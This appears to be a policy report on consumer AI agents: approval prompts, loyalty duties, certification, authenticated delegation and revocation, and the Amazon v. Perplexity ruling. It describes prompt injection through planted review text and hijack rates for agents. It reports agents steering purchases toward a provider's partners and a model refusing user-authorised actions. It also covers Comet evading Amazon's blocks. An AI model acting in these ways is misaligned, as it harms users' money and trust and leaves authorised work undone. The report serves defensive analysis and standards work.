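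The day was a short simulation with no real money, and Yan did not randomly assign everyone in the standing-rules group. The two experiments' results may differ partly because of their prompts. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused, while Anthropic's testers saw technical commands that were almost all harmless. Unclear prompts also cause problems outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and attributed 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command without its effect. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval.

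A standard should require a few prompts at fixed points, each showing what will happen if the user approves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action. If an action would exceed a firm limit the user has set, such as a spending cap, the software should block it instead of prompting, because prompts are easy to approve without thinking. The user should have to change the limit deliberately before the action can go ahead.

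Hsu and colleagues use approval logs to check whether the prompts work, looking at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or refuse a proposal. They also suggest inserting wrong but harmless proposals to see how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues no longer classify the agent as one that a human supervises step by step.

An agent that asks more questions isn't necessarily safer. In Liu's test, models that served users better tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions (rank correlation −0.67). A simple rule-following program completed every task correctly and asked no unnecessary questions, while a version that asked before each step averaged 2.12 unnecessary questions per task. An assessor can therefore count both the questions an agent should have asked and those it could have skipped.

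### Loyalty as a standard

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example of disloyalty. A user wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The agent has stayed within her budget, and she may never learn about the cheaper offer.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a legal duty of loyalty for the companies behind agents, starting in areas such as finance and healthcare. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, avoid steering users to their own products or partners at the users' expense, use data only for the user's task, and get consent before certain high-stakes acts. The researchers consider disclosure alone insufficient because the user can't see the options the agent rejected and may not be watching when it chooses. The duty could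 cost users money, since a free agent funded by sales commissions might have to charge a subscription.

The consumer organisation Consumer Reports and a Stanford University lab are trying to make agents' loyalty to their users measurable. Their joint project plans an open and neutral rating service for agents (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Loyal Agents*). Greenwood (2026) developed a test for the project in *Loyal Agent Evals*. Courts have not settled whether agent companies owe users fiduciary duties, the strict duties that a lawyer owes a client. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of four leading chatbots and found that none accepted such duties. Greenwood proposes that providers promise specific behaviour by contract, such as never letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosure. Software then checks the agent's answers against the promises.

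In the trial run, GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, received the contract in its instructions. An AI judge passed it on 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. It failed mostly by refusing to do things the user had authorised. Only two scenarios contained a conflict of interest, and the model passed both, but two scenarios are far too few to establish loyalty. Greenwood states that the results are not a certification.

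A harder problem is that a model could pass every loyalty test while the provider cheats its users. In a sample scenario, the model can see a 3% commission from Samsung and Best Buy in the request for a television. A disloyal provider would be more likely to hide the bias, for instance by removing cheaper offers before the model sees the list.

Assessors can do better at measuring whether outsiders turn an agent against its user. LoyalAgent-Bench, from a paper also called *Loyal Agents* (2026), has 10,298 samples that cover situations such as bargaining, where an agent might reveal something the other side can exploit. Liu tested how agents respond to offers that platforms make to customers who try to cancel. No agent accepted one when the user's instructions included a sentence ruling such offers out, but without that sentence four models accepted offers or pauses.

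An investigator looking for steering by the provider itself would need records of the offers the agent considered and the commissions attached to them, and could then compare similar purchases with and without a commission. This would take many purchases because agents differ so much in their ordinary preferences. Individual users are unlikely to do it. Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that the breach is invisible to the user and the loss is usually small, so private lawsuits would not be enough.

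### Matching the requirements to the harm

Agents would be useless for small errands if every errand had to meet every requirement in full. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, mainly by how easily someone can reverse them. The classes range from reading data to moving funds and creating other agents. The table applies this idea to four consumer errands, using illustrative requirements.

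| | Read a public price | Place a $60 order | Post publicly | Send a $5,000 transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user undo it? | Nothing to undo | Usually, until dispatch | She can delete it, but others may have copied it | Often not |
| Authority | No account access | Named shop, with caps per order and per week | Named account, one post | Named recipient, exact amount, single use |
| Confirmation | None | Only if the goods or price depart from her request | She approves the exact text | She approves the recipient and amount on the bank's own screen |
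| Tests before access | None beyond basic identification | Hijacking, spending cap, revocation | The same, plus leaks of private data | Independent assessment of the whole system, including helper agents |
| In use and afterwards | Rate limit | Receipt and time to cancel | Record of the approved text | Immediate notice, a delay before release, incident report if it goes wrong |

The price of an action is only a rough guide to the harm it could do. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* rates returning goods as riskier than buying them, because a return involves deadlines, eligibility rules and several companies' records. Reading private data can also be risky, so checking a bank balance doesn't belong in the first column. Yan's participants refused the public post more often than any other extra action, even though it costs nothing.

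Small actions can also add up. A hijacked agent that is allowed to place $60 orders without approval can spend more than $5,000 in 84 orders, so the second column includes a weekly cap. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies an approval screen that links each new request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect.

### What a certificate can establish

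Chan and colleagues define certification infrastructure as tools for making, verifying and revoking certificates for agents. A certificate contains claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without supervision, or how it handles sensitive information. Anyone relying on a certificate must be able to verify its claims and confirm that it belongs to the agent they are dealing with.

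In this definition the claims can come from a user, a provider or an outside auditor, so a store needs to know who checked them. Hsu and colleagues use three levels of assessment. At the first, the organisation using the agent compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. At the second, the organisation tests the agent. At the third, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. At every level, an agent that fails a critical safety condition can't be certified, however good its average score.

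A certificate can show that a particular version of an agent had certain controls and passed certain tests on a given date, but not that the agent will never go wrong. Chan and colleagues note that it may be hard to provide useful bounds on whether an agent will ever break a safety constraint, and they warn of a false sense of security.

If an agent withstands *n* independent attacks without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which makes *p* about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds therefore takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and even then the result covers only attacks like those in the test.

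Certifiers can fail too. TRUSTe, now TrustArc, certified websites' privacy practices, but Chan and colleagues cite research finding that it often carried out no checks. Another study they cite found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Untrustworthy sites may have had more to gain from certification. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to publish how they work.

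### When a certificate goes stale

An agent's behaviour depends on its settings as well as its model. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hijacked GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when OpenAI's coding tool gave it full access, and in 5.83% when the tool reviewed its actions automatically. A store would have learned little about either product from a certificate for "GPT-5.6 Sol". Hsu and colleagues therefore attach the certificate to a deployment, meaning the model version and its surrounding software, tools, credentials, operating environment and responsible owner.

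Some changes to an agent happen without any decision by the provider. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) identifies several, including memories that build up outdated assumptions and outside tools that change what a command does without notice. Consumer agents are also difficult to assess because each user's copy has its own memory and connected accounts, and nobody can assess 10 million copies separately. Hsu and colleagues address a similar problem at banks where thousands of employees build agents on a shared system. An assessor certifies the limits that the system enforces on every agent. If one agent exceeds those limits, all the certificates that rely on them become void.

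Software can detect many changes to an agent. *Anumati* (2026) proposes a digital fingerprint of the agent's model, tools and settings, including its system prompt (the provider's standing instructions). If any of these changes, the fingerprint changes too, and certain changes trigger a new request for consent. A certifier could use the same method, but someone would still have to decide which changes matter, because correcting a typo changes the fingerprint just as replacing the model does.

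A new model, a more consequential type of action or the removal of an important safeguard should trigger a full assessment. Edited prompts and updated tools could trigger a retest of the functions they affect. A serious incident or a new kind of attack should trigger new testing even if the agent hasn't changed, and an expiry date on the certificate would catch gradual drift. Providers should be able to install security fixes immediately and retest afterwards, because suspending the certificate after every update would give them a reason to delay repairs.

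DO-330 is a standard for software tools used in aircraft development. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that in disputed cases, it requires the applicant to prove that a change doesn't affect the certified result. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the EU's AI Act exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them at the first one.

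### Should the platform's own agent meet the same list?

The requirements depend on what an agent can do, so the platform's own assistant should meet the same requirements as outside agents for the same actions. If a shop lets its own assistant reorder with one tap but makes outside agents get fresh approval each time, it should be able to show a measured difference in risk.

The evidence that an agent meets a requirement can take different forms. For example, an in-house assistant may not need an outside access token, but the user still needs a way to switch it off and confirm that it has stopped. An in-house or outside agent that sees only one shop's data can skip tests for leaks between accounts.

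A platform's own assistant needs the loyalty requirement at least as much as an outside agent does, because the platform may profit when its assistant steers customers. Amazon combined its shopping agents into Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, and Genasci Smith and colleagues report that users don't learn how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives or whether advertising relationships affect its recommendations. A platform can reasonably argue that its assistant needs less outside scrutiny for wrong orders, since customers notice and complain about them, and the platform loses money on refunds and on customers who leave. That argument is much weaker for steering, which customers may not notice.

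## How can a platform check that a user sent the agent?

A store can enforce a user's limits on an agent, or cut the agent off at the user's request, only if it can tell the agent from the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) lists three things a store should be able to verify: that a visitor is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The paper's term for this is authenticated delegation. Authentication means confirming who someone is, and authorisation means deciding what they may do.

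### Why borrowing a login is unsafe

The easiest way to let an agent into an account is to give it the password. The grocer's site accepts the password and puts a session cookie, a string that identifies the login, in the agent's browser. The site then treats whoever sends that cookie as the customer. If the agent works in a browser where the customer has already logged in, it doesn't need her password, but it sends the same cookie she does.

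In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an OpenID Foundation white paper, South calls this impersonation and warns that logs often record an agent's actions exactly as they record the user's. Suppose the grocer's records show an order for six bottles of wine that the customer denies placing. She may have forgotten it, her agent may have misread a request, someone may have hijacked the agent with planted text, or a thief may have used her password. The grocer would want to respond differently in each case, but the records could look the same.

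A login also gives the agent access to the whole account, whatever the task, and revoking it may log out the user's own devices. A password the agent holds can also leak, because a prompt injection may extract anything in the text the model reads. South and colleagues raise a similar concern about giving an agent card details and telling it to stay within a budget.

### One grocery order, step by step

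With OAuth 2.0, the agent gets a token instead of the user's password and can keep using the token while the user is offline. The grocer could support OAuth and offer a permission for a single order with a spending cap.

The $120 order could then go as follows:

1. The agent sends the user to the grocer's own login page, so the agent never sees her password. She may instead sign in through a company such as Google, using OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth. That company, the OpenID provider, gives the grocer an ID token, which is a signed statement of who she is.
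2. The grocer shows her which agent is asking and what it wants, which is to read her past orders and place one order of up to $120 by Thursday. She agrees to this scope.
3. The grocer sends a one-time code back through her browser, and the agent exchanges it for an access token. A safeguard called PKCE makes the agent prove that it started the process, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it.
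4. The agent fills a basket worth $112 and sends the order with the token. It also proves its own identity by signing the request with a secret key.
5. The grocer checks the token, the signature and the order, and accepts it.
6. The user later removes the agent in the grocer's settings. The grocer cancels the token and refuses the agent's next request, while her own password and sessions keep working.

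The agent's signature matters because an ordinary access token works for anyone who has a copy. A sender-constrained token prevents this by working only for the holder of a particular key. According to South's white paper, FAPI, a stricter profile of OAuth for banking and other high-risk services, requires sender-constrained tokens.

Ordinary software can make all the grocer's checks, with no language model involved:

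| What the grocer checks | Request it accepts | Request it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Has the token expired? | An order on Wednesday | An order on Friday |
| Is the right agent using it? | A request signed with the agent's key | A copied token sent by another program |
| Does the scope cover this action? | Placing an order | Changing the delivery address |
| Is the order within the cap? | A $112 basket | A $121 basket |
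| Has the user revoked it? | An order before she removes the agent | Any request afterwards |

The token should name both the user and the agent, so that the grocer can see from its log that a particular agent placed the order for her. In the dispute over the wine, the grocer would at least know whether the order came through the agent's token or through her own login.

This depends on the grocer knowing who is behind the agent. Some systems let any program register automatically and receive an identifier. South's white paper calls this a critical security flaw, because the identifier can't be traced to an accountable developer or company.

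### A delegation that many stores can read

An OAuth grant covers one store, but an agent may need to prove its authority to stores that have never dealt with it. South and colleagues propose a delegation credential for this purpose. The user signs in to her OpenID provider and registers the agent there, which the agent's provider could do for her in the background. The credential then combines three tokens:

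- her ID token, the same kind that people use in everyday logins
- an agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations
- a delegation token, which she signs, and which refers to the other two and can state the scope, the expiry date and where to check for revocation.

Any store that trusts the OpenID provider can verify that the three belong together. The description of the agent can matter as much as its name. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever the doctor can, but the agent reads only text and ignores a specialist's video assessment. If the credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

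Writing the scope is harder than signing it. If a user asks for "last week's groceries, no more than $120", software can enforce the spending limit exactly, but the grocery list needs interpretation if an item is out of stock. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's words into fixed rules, which the user then checks. They concede that the user may miss a mistranslation and that a prompt injection could make the model write broader rules than the user intended. They therefore prefer to limit which resources the agent can reach, such as accounts, files and payment methods, which software can list and block reliably. They propose a design and leave tests of the translation to future work.

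Even with the credential, a user may still have to sign in and approve the agent separately at each store, much as she would when connecting a new email program to several accounts. Skipping those sign-ins weakens the check that a token is still valid.

### Signed requests on the open web

OAuth doesn't help with an agent that clicks through a website like a customer. Web Bot Auth, described in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is a proposed way for such an agent to identify itself without prior arrangement with the site.

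The agent's provider creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public one at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The store fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. Unlike a plain label, a valid signature can come only from someone with the private key.

A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. At a minimum, it must cover the store's domain, the provider's key address and the times when the signature was created and expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. If the signature covers nothing else, someone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the same store until it expires. The agent can also sign the page address and a digest of the request's contents, which changes if the contents do. A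 grocer that accepts orders this way should require the digest, because without it the signature doesn't show that the agent sent that particular basket.

Even a fully signed request identifies only a web address and a key. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. They leave delegation out of the protocol, so the grocer would still need an OAuth token or something similar to know that this customer had sent the agent.

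Web Bot Auth is still being standardized. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) started in October 2025 and planned to submit its authentication specification for approval by the end of April 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page. Meunier and Major's draft became a working-group document only on 1 September 2026, and it expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Companies can already use the protocol, and several have published software for it, but its details may change.

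### Signed mandates for purchases

A bank that receives a card payment from an agent needs evidence of what the cardholder agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records her agreement in mandates, which are signed digital documents. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, describes two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the user wants to buy, and a payment mandate covers how she wants to pay. (An earlier version of AP2 used the names intent mandate and cart mandate.)

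Each mandate starts open and later becomes closed. In the grocery example, the open checkout mandate might specify the grocer, last week's items and delivery on Thursday, while the open payment mandate specifies the user's card and a maximum of $120. When the agent has a final basket worth $112, the closed mandates authorise that amount for that basket. The user approves the basket herself if she is present; otherwise, the agent can complete the purchase under her open mandates. If anyone later raises the price or alters a mandate, the other parties can detect the change.

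Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is meant to prove what the user agreed to. It links her to a cryptographic key, often through the login on her device, and records her limits in a form that the shop, the card network and the bank can each check. It can also show each of them a different part of the record. For instance, the grocer could see the basket without learning more than it needs about how she pays, and the bank could verify the amount without seeing the basket.

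These records could make disputes easier to settle. If the agent spends $140, the mandate shows that it exceeded her limit. If it spends $112 on the wrong coffee, the outcome of the dispute depends on how precisely the mandate described the coffee.

Both specifications are public but unfinished. Verifiable Intent was introduced in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, and the FIDO Alliance announced on 28 April that it would draw on both for its own standards. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes them as initial contributions that a working group will evaluate and develop further. When Google donated AP2, it released version 0.2, which added payments with no human present. EMVCo, the body behind chip-card specifications, is also drafting a framework that would let shops, banks and card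 networks see what a consumer authorised. They don't routinely exchange that information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that no one had yet settled how to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction. FIDO is developing standards to fill this gap, so it has an interest in presenting it as urgent, but the unfinished specifications support his assessment.

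Mandates also cover only purchases. An agent that posts a review or changes an account setting needs another form of authorisation, such as OAuth.

### Chains of agents

The user's agent may pass parts of a job to other agents, such as one helper to compare prices and another to place the order. The price helper needs no access to her account. The ordering helper needs permission to place one order of up to $120, but not to see her full order history. Each helper should receive narrower permission than the agent that called it, a practice security engineers call scope attenuation. The grocer then has to verify each delegation back to the user.

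South's white paper describes two ways to narrow an agent's token when it calls a helper. With OAuth token exchange, the agent requests a narrower token from a central server for each call. The server can apply the user's rules and cancel tokens, but each request adds a delay. Token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let the agent add restrictions without contacting the server. This is faster and works across organisations, but cancelling the tokens is harder because the server may have no record of the narrower ones.

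An instruction can also change meaning as it passes between agents. South and colleagues suggest that the helper reply with its own structured version of the limits, for example "read-only access" to two named columns of a dataset. The user or the first agent approves that version before the helper starts. The user's approval is more reliable, because an agent can misstate what she authorised.

Web Bot Auth can record some of the software that handled a request, but not whether one program authorised another to act for it. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent that contacts a store through a browser run by another company. The agent and the browser both sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. The store can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

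### How quickly revocation takes effect

The grocer in the example can revoke access immediately because it issues the token, keeps a record of it and checks that record at each request. Many systems instead use self-contained tokens, which let a store check the signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer. This is faster, but the store may accept a token that has been revoked.

Such a token keeps working until it expires. If it lasts an hour and the user revokes it at a random moment, it works for another 30 minutes on average and an hour at worst. A five-minute token reduces the average to two and a half minutes. For a recurring errand, the agent can hold a separate refresh token and exchange it for new short-lived tokens, so the user doesn't have to approve the agent again every five minutes. If the user cancels the refresh token, the agent can't get new tokens.

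Limits on a token's use can reduce the damage even when revocation is slow. A token for one order of up to $120 can cost the user at most $120, plus whatever it takes to fix the mistake. South's white paper recommends such limits for fast agents, which can do a lot in five minutes. For the limit to hold, someone must count uses across all the stores that accept the token. Otherwise, the agent could use it once at each store.

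Revoking access across a chain of agents is "largely unsolved", according to the white paper. A user can cancel her main agent's access, but there is no clear way to cut off helpers that already hold narrower tokens, which they can use without contacting the issuer. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets companies notify each other about revocations in near real time, but it helps only if every company involved uses it.

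Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism. If someone steals a provider's signing key, the provider can remove the matching public key from its web address, but stores may keep using a saved copy. A sample response in Meunier and Major's draft lets them keep it for 24 hours. This delay affects all the provider's users. A user who wants to revoke only her own agent's access has to do so through her account.

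Revoking an agent's credentials also differs from deleting its identity. The white paper warns that a compromised agent may keep its registration and trusted relationships after its current token stops working. A user who removes a hijacked agent should therefore expect the provider to close the agent's other access. None of these measures can recall an order that has already shipped.

### What a valid credential leaves open

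Suppose a product review contains planted text instructing the agent to add a $40 jar of vitamins. The agent drops some of the usual groceries to make room and submits a $118 basket. The grocer accepts it because the token is genuine, the agent's signature is valid and the order is within the cap. If the user wasn't present at checkout, the agent could also produce valid closed mandates, unless the user's open mandate precisely listed the permitted goods.

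Disloyal agents can pass the same checks. An agent that buys the more expensive item from its provider's partner can still have a valid credential, as long as it stays within the budget. Credentials prove who authorised what, within the limits someone wrote down, but they don't show that the agent chose well or that its provider had no stake in the choice.

A signature doesn't prove that the user understood what she signed, because someone who approves prompts by reflex also produces valid signatures. South and colleagues' agent-ID token could carry a safety certificate, but a store would still have to decide whether to trust its issuer.

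Stores still benefit a lot from separating these problems. A grocer that knows an order came from an authorised agent can stop treating it as a possible stolen login and look at the agent's conduct instead. If many customers of the same agent suddenly order vitamins, the grocer can see the pattern and pause that agent's orders without blocking the customers' own logins.

### Privacy and the risk of singling out rivals

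The information that lets a store investigate an agent can also reveal a lot about its user. An OpenID provider that handles her agent's sign-ins can see which services the agent visits and build a profile of her. Using a different pseudonym at each store makes it harder for stores to compare records, but the provider may still be able to link the pseudonyms. South and colleagues suggest using verifiable credentials instead, which are signed digital documents that the user holds. She can disclose only the facts a store needs, without involving the same provider each time. They consider this better for privacy but note that the OpenID system has more mature tools, such as those for revocation.

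Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual. A company with millions of users can easily follow that advice because all their agents can share the company's web address. This is harder for someone who runs an agent on her own computer. If only she uses her key, every signed request identifies her, even when she is just reading public prices. The agent advocates that Kapoor and colleagues favour could run on a user's own hardware, so mandatory signatures may cause the most difficulty for some of the agents designed to protect users.

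Signatures also make it easy for a store to block a particular agent, because they label each request more reliably than the cruder methods stores already use. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, warn that identification lets sites "precisely discriminate against specific bots", even ones acting in the public interest. A store could admit its partner's agent and refuse a rival's without testing either. Providers might then stop signing, since signing would make their agents easier to exclude. If stores respond by refusing all unsigned automated traffic, the result is close to the two-tiered web that South's white paper anticipates, where identified agents have access and anonymous ones face restrictions.

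Meunier and Major's draft states that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated, human or evading anything, and gives a site no grounds for different treatment. But the protocol can't stop a site from treating unsigned requests differently, and the draft leaves that decision to the site.

Rescorla and Barnes propose a way to show that an agent has approval without showing which agent it is. The agent registers with an organisation they call an anchor, which might check that the agent's operator is a registered company. To show a store that the anchor has approved it, the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the facts behind it. The store then issues the agent an anonymous credential with a usage limit. The store can block requests above the limit, but it can't use the credential to tell approved agents apart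 or link an agent's visits.

The store also gives up a good deal of control. It can't keep a list of banned agents or audit one agent's behaviour, and it may find it harder to notice someone trying stolen passwords in bulk. It can still refuse everyone approved by a certain anchor, and may recognise some agents by their internet addresses. The proposal is at an early stage, and Rescorla and Barnes say it has had no significant security analysis. Still, the IETF working group scheduled 40 minutes for it in July 2026, the same as for signed requests, according to the IETF agenda.

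Anonymous credentials seem best suited to public pages, where a store mainly needs to keep traffic manageable and has little reason to know whose agent is comparing prices. Once an agent enters a customer's account, the store already knows the customer, and it needs to trace mistakes and stop a compromised agent. Identifying the agent at that point reduces privacy less and improves safety more than it would on public pages, but the store could also use the agent's identity to block a competitor.

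## May a platform shut out an agent its user has authorised?

Amazon wanted Perplexity's shopping agent to label itself, which would have let Amazon block it. Perplexity declined, and Amazon sued. In August 2026 a US appeals court held that Perplexity had probably not broken anti-hacking laws, but it did not order Amazon to let the agent in. American platforms can still try to use contracts or technical measures to keep out agents their customers have chosen.

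### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025. Judge Milan Smith explains in the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), that Comet runs on the user's computer, like Chrome, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, her browser requests the page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send an instruction back to her computer. The Assistant then carries it out on the page in her browser.

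Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the launch. The companies disagreed mainly over the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends with each request to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal that an agent was active.

Amazon also tried technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Neither kept Comet out. The investor feed Rallies, in *Amazon Wins Injunction Blocking AI Shopping Agent, Orders Customer Data Deletion*, reports that Comet got past a block in August 2025. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's string to get past that block, and the appeals court did not decide the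 question.

Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user. Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to a summary on Mondaq. Amazon had launched its own AI agents in 2025.

### The anti-hacking law and the first ruling

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Under the part of the CFAA at issue, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information as a result. It also had to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Because the same wording defines a crime, a broad reading in a lawsuit between companies also widens the criminal law.

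Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power ran a website that showed a user's contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion that rewarded users for inviting others, it caused messages to go to their friends within Facebook. Power carried on after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule as allowing a platform to revoke another company's access even when users have voluntarily shared their logins with that company.

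Under that rule, the platform's refusal outweighs the user's permission, which hurts third-party agents. Judge Maxine Chesney relied on it in the trial court on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and that it sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. Amazon easily met the $5,000 threshold with costs such as staff time spent on tools to detect and block Comet.

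Chesney, who had indicated that the case was a close call, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. The injunction barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data those agents had obtained. The ban never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week to allow an appeal and the Ninth Circuit then paused it, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

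### Who "accessed" Amazon's computers?

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Amazon similarly argued that Perplexity is responsible for what the Assistant does in the account because Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop.

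The three judges sided with Perplexity on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person or a company. In the court's view, the Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it can't be the one accessing a computer.

The judges then asked whether Perplexity had used this tool to access Amazon's computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or part of one, such as a folder or database. Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. Perplexity received screenshots from her computer and sent instructions back to it, and the judges held that this alone did not amount to entry. The user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason, although the state's definition of access may be broader.

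The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. If Perplexity was trespassing, its customers might be guilty of helping, and the court doubted that Congress meant to criminalise people who shop with an AI browser. A broad reading could also have affected journalists and researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the case, pointed out that they study platforms with tools that rely on volunteers' accounts.

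*Power Ventures* is still a precedent against a provider that enters a platform's computers. Smith notes in the Perplexity opinion that the earlier judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had spent most of their analysis on authorisation. The Perplexity court focused on access instead, and Perplexity won because it had not entered Amazon's computers. The court therefore never decided whether a customer's permission can override a platform's refusal.

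But the route the data takes can't be the whole test. A criminal who secretly controls a stranger's laptop and makes it log in to her bank doesn't contact the bank directly either, yet nobody would call the laptop's owner the intruder. Who is in control must matter too. The court left room for this by declining to say whether, on other facts, a developer might gain entry by controlling an agent. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on a post by McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), calls the point at which the provider becomes the legal actor an "undefined and currently invisible line". He expects inconsistent rulings and high defence costs.

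### How the court weighed the security evidence

Amazon also argued that Comet was dangerous and said that several security researchers had corroborated the risks. Its later petition for a rehearing called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. Perplexity replied that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks, and that Perplexity had since dealt with them.

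The judges found Amazon's evidence weak. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. The judges accepted that the declaration gave some support to the claim that the Assistant could introduce security risks, but thought Perplexity's improvements at least partly answered that concern. Amazon also argued that it would lose customers' goodwill because the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, but the judges considered this harm too abstract.

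The court was deciding, on written evidence from two opposing companies, whether Amazon would suffer irreparable harm before a trial. It did not find that Comet is safe. A hijacked browser agent may do most of its damage in the user's email or bank account, and those losses carry little weight in a test of harm to Amazon. The weakness that Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in Comet is a good reason for a user to worry, but it has little bearing on whether Perplexity broke into Amazon.

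### Terms of service and other claims

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit then returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law rather than hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how those servers communicate, because the August ruling depended on their having no direct contact with Amazon's. The trial court does not seem to have ruled on the new complaint yet.

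A footnote in Smith's Ninth Circuit opinion states that the ruling does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that scraping public LinkedIn profiles did not break the CFAA, but the trial court later found that its scraping and use of fake profiles had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts.

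Contract terms are hard to use against an agent's provider, though. The shopper agreed to Amazon's conditions when she opened her account, but Perplexity may never have agreed to them. If the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon, she is also the one who breaks its rules. Delegating to an agent doesn't help her, because she can only pass on rights she has, and the terms may not allow her to use an agent.

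Suing customers would be terrible publicity for a shop. Closing their accounts would be easier, and the threat of closure alone might put many people off using an agent. Goldman sees a wider problem if sites rely more on contractual barriers, since people could breach a contract by accident unless they checked the rules of every site they visit. But he also asks why the law shouldn't back a site owner that has clearly stated its wishes. He says owners need that legal backing against hostile attacks, but will also claim more of it than they should.

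Platforms can also bring claims directly against the provider. Wilson Sonsini lists three that the court did not address:

- trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case a company's servers
- tortious interference, which can cover deliberately causing customers to break their contracts
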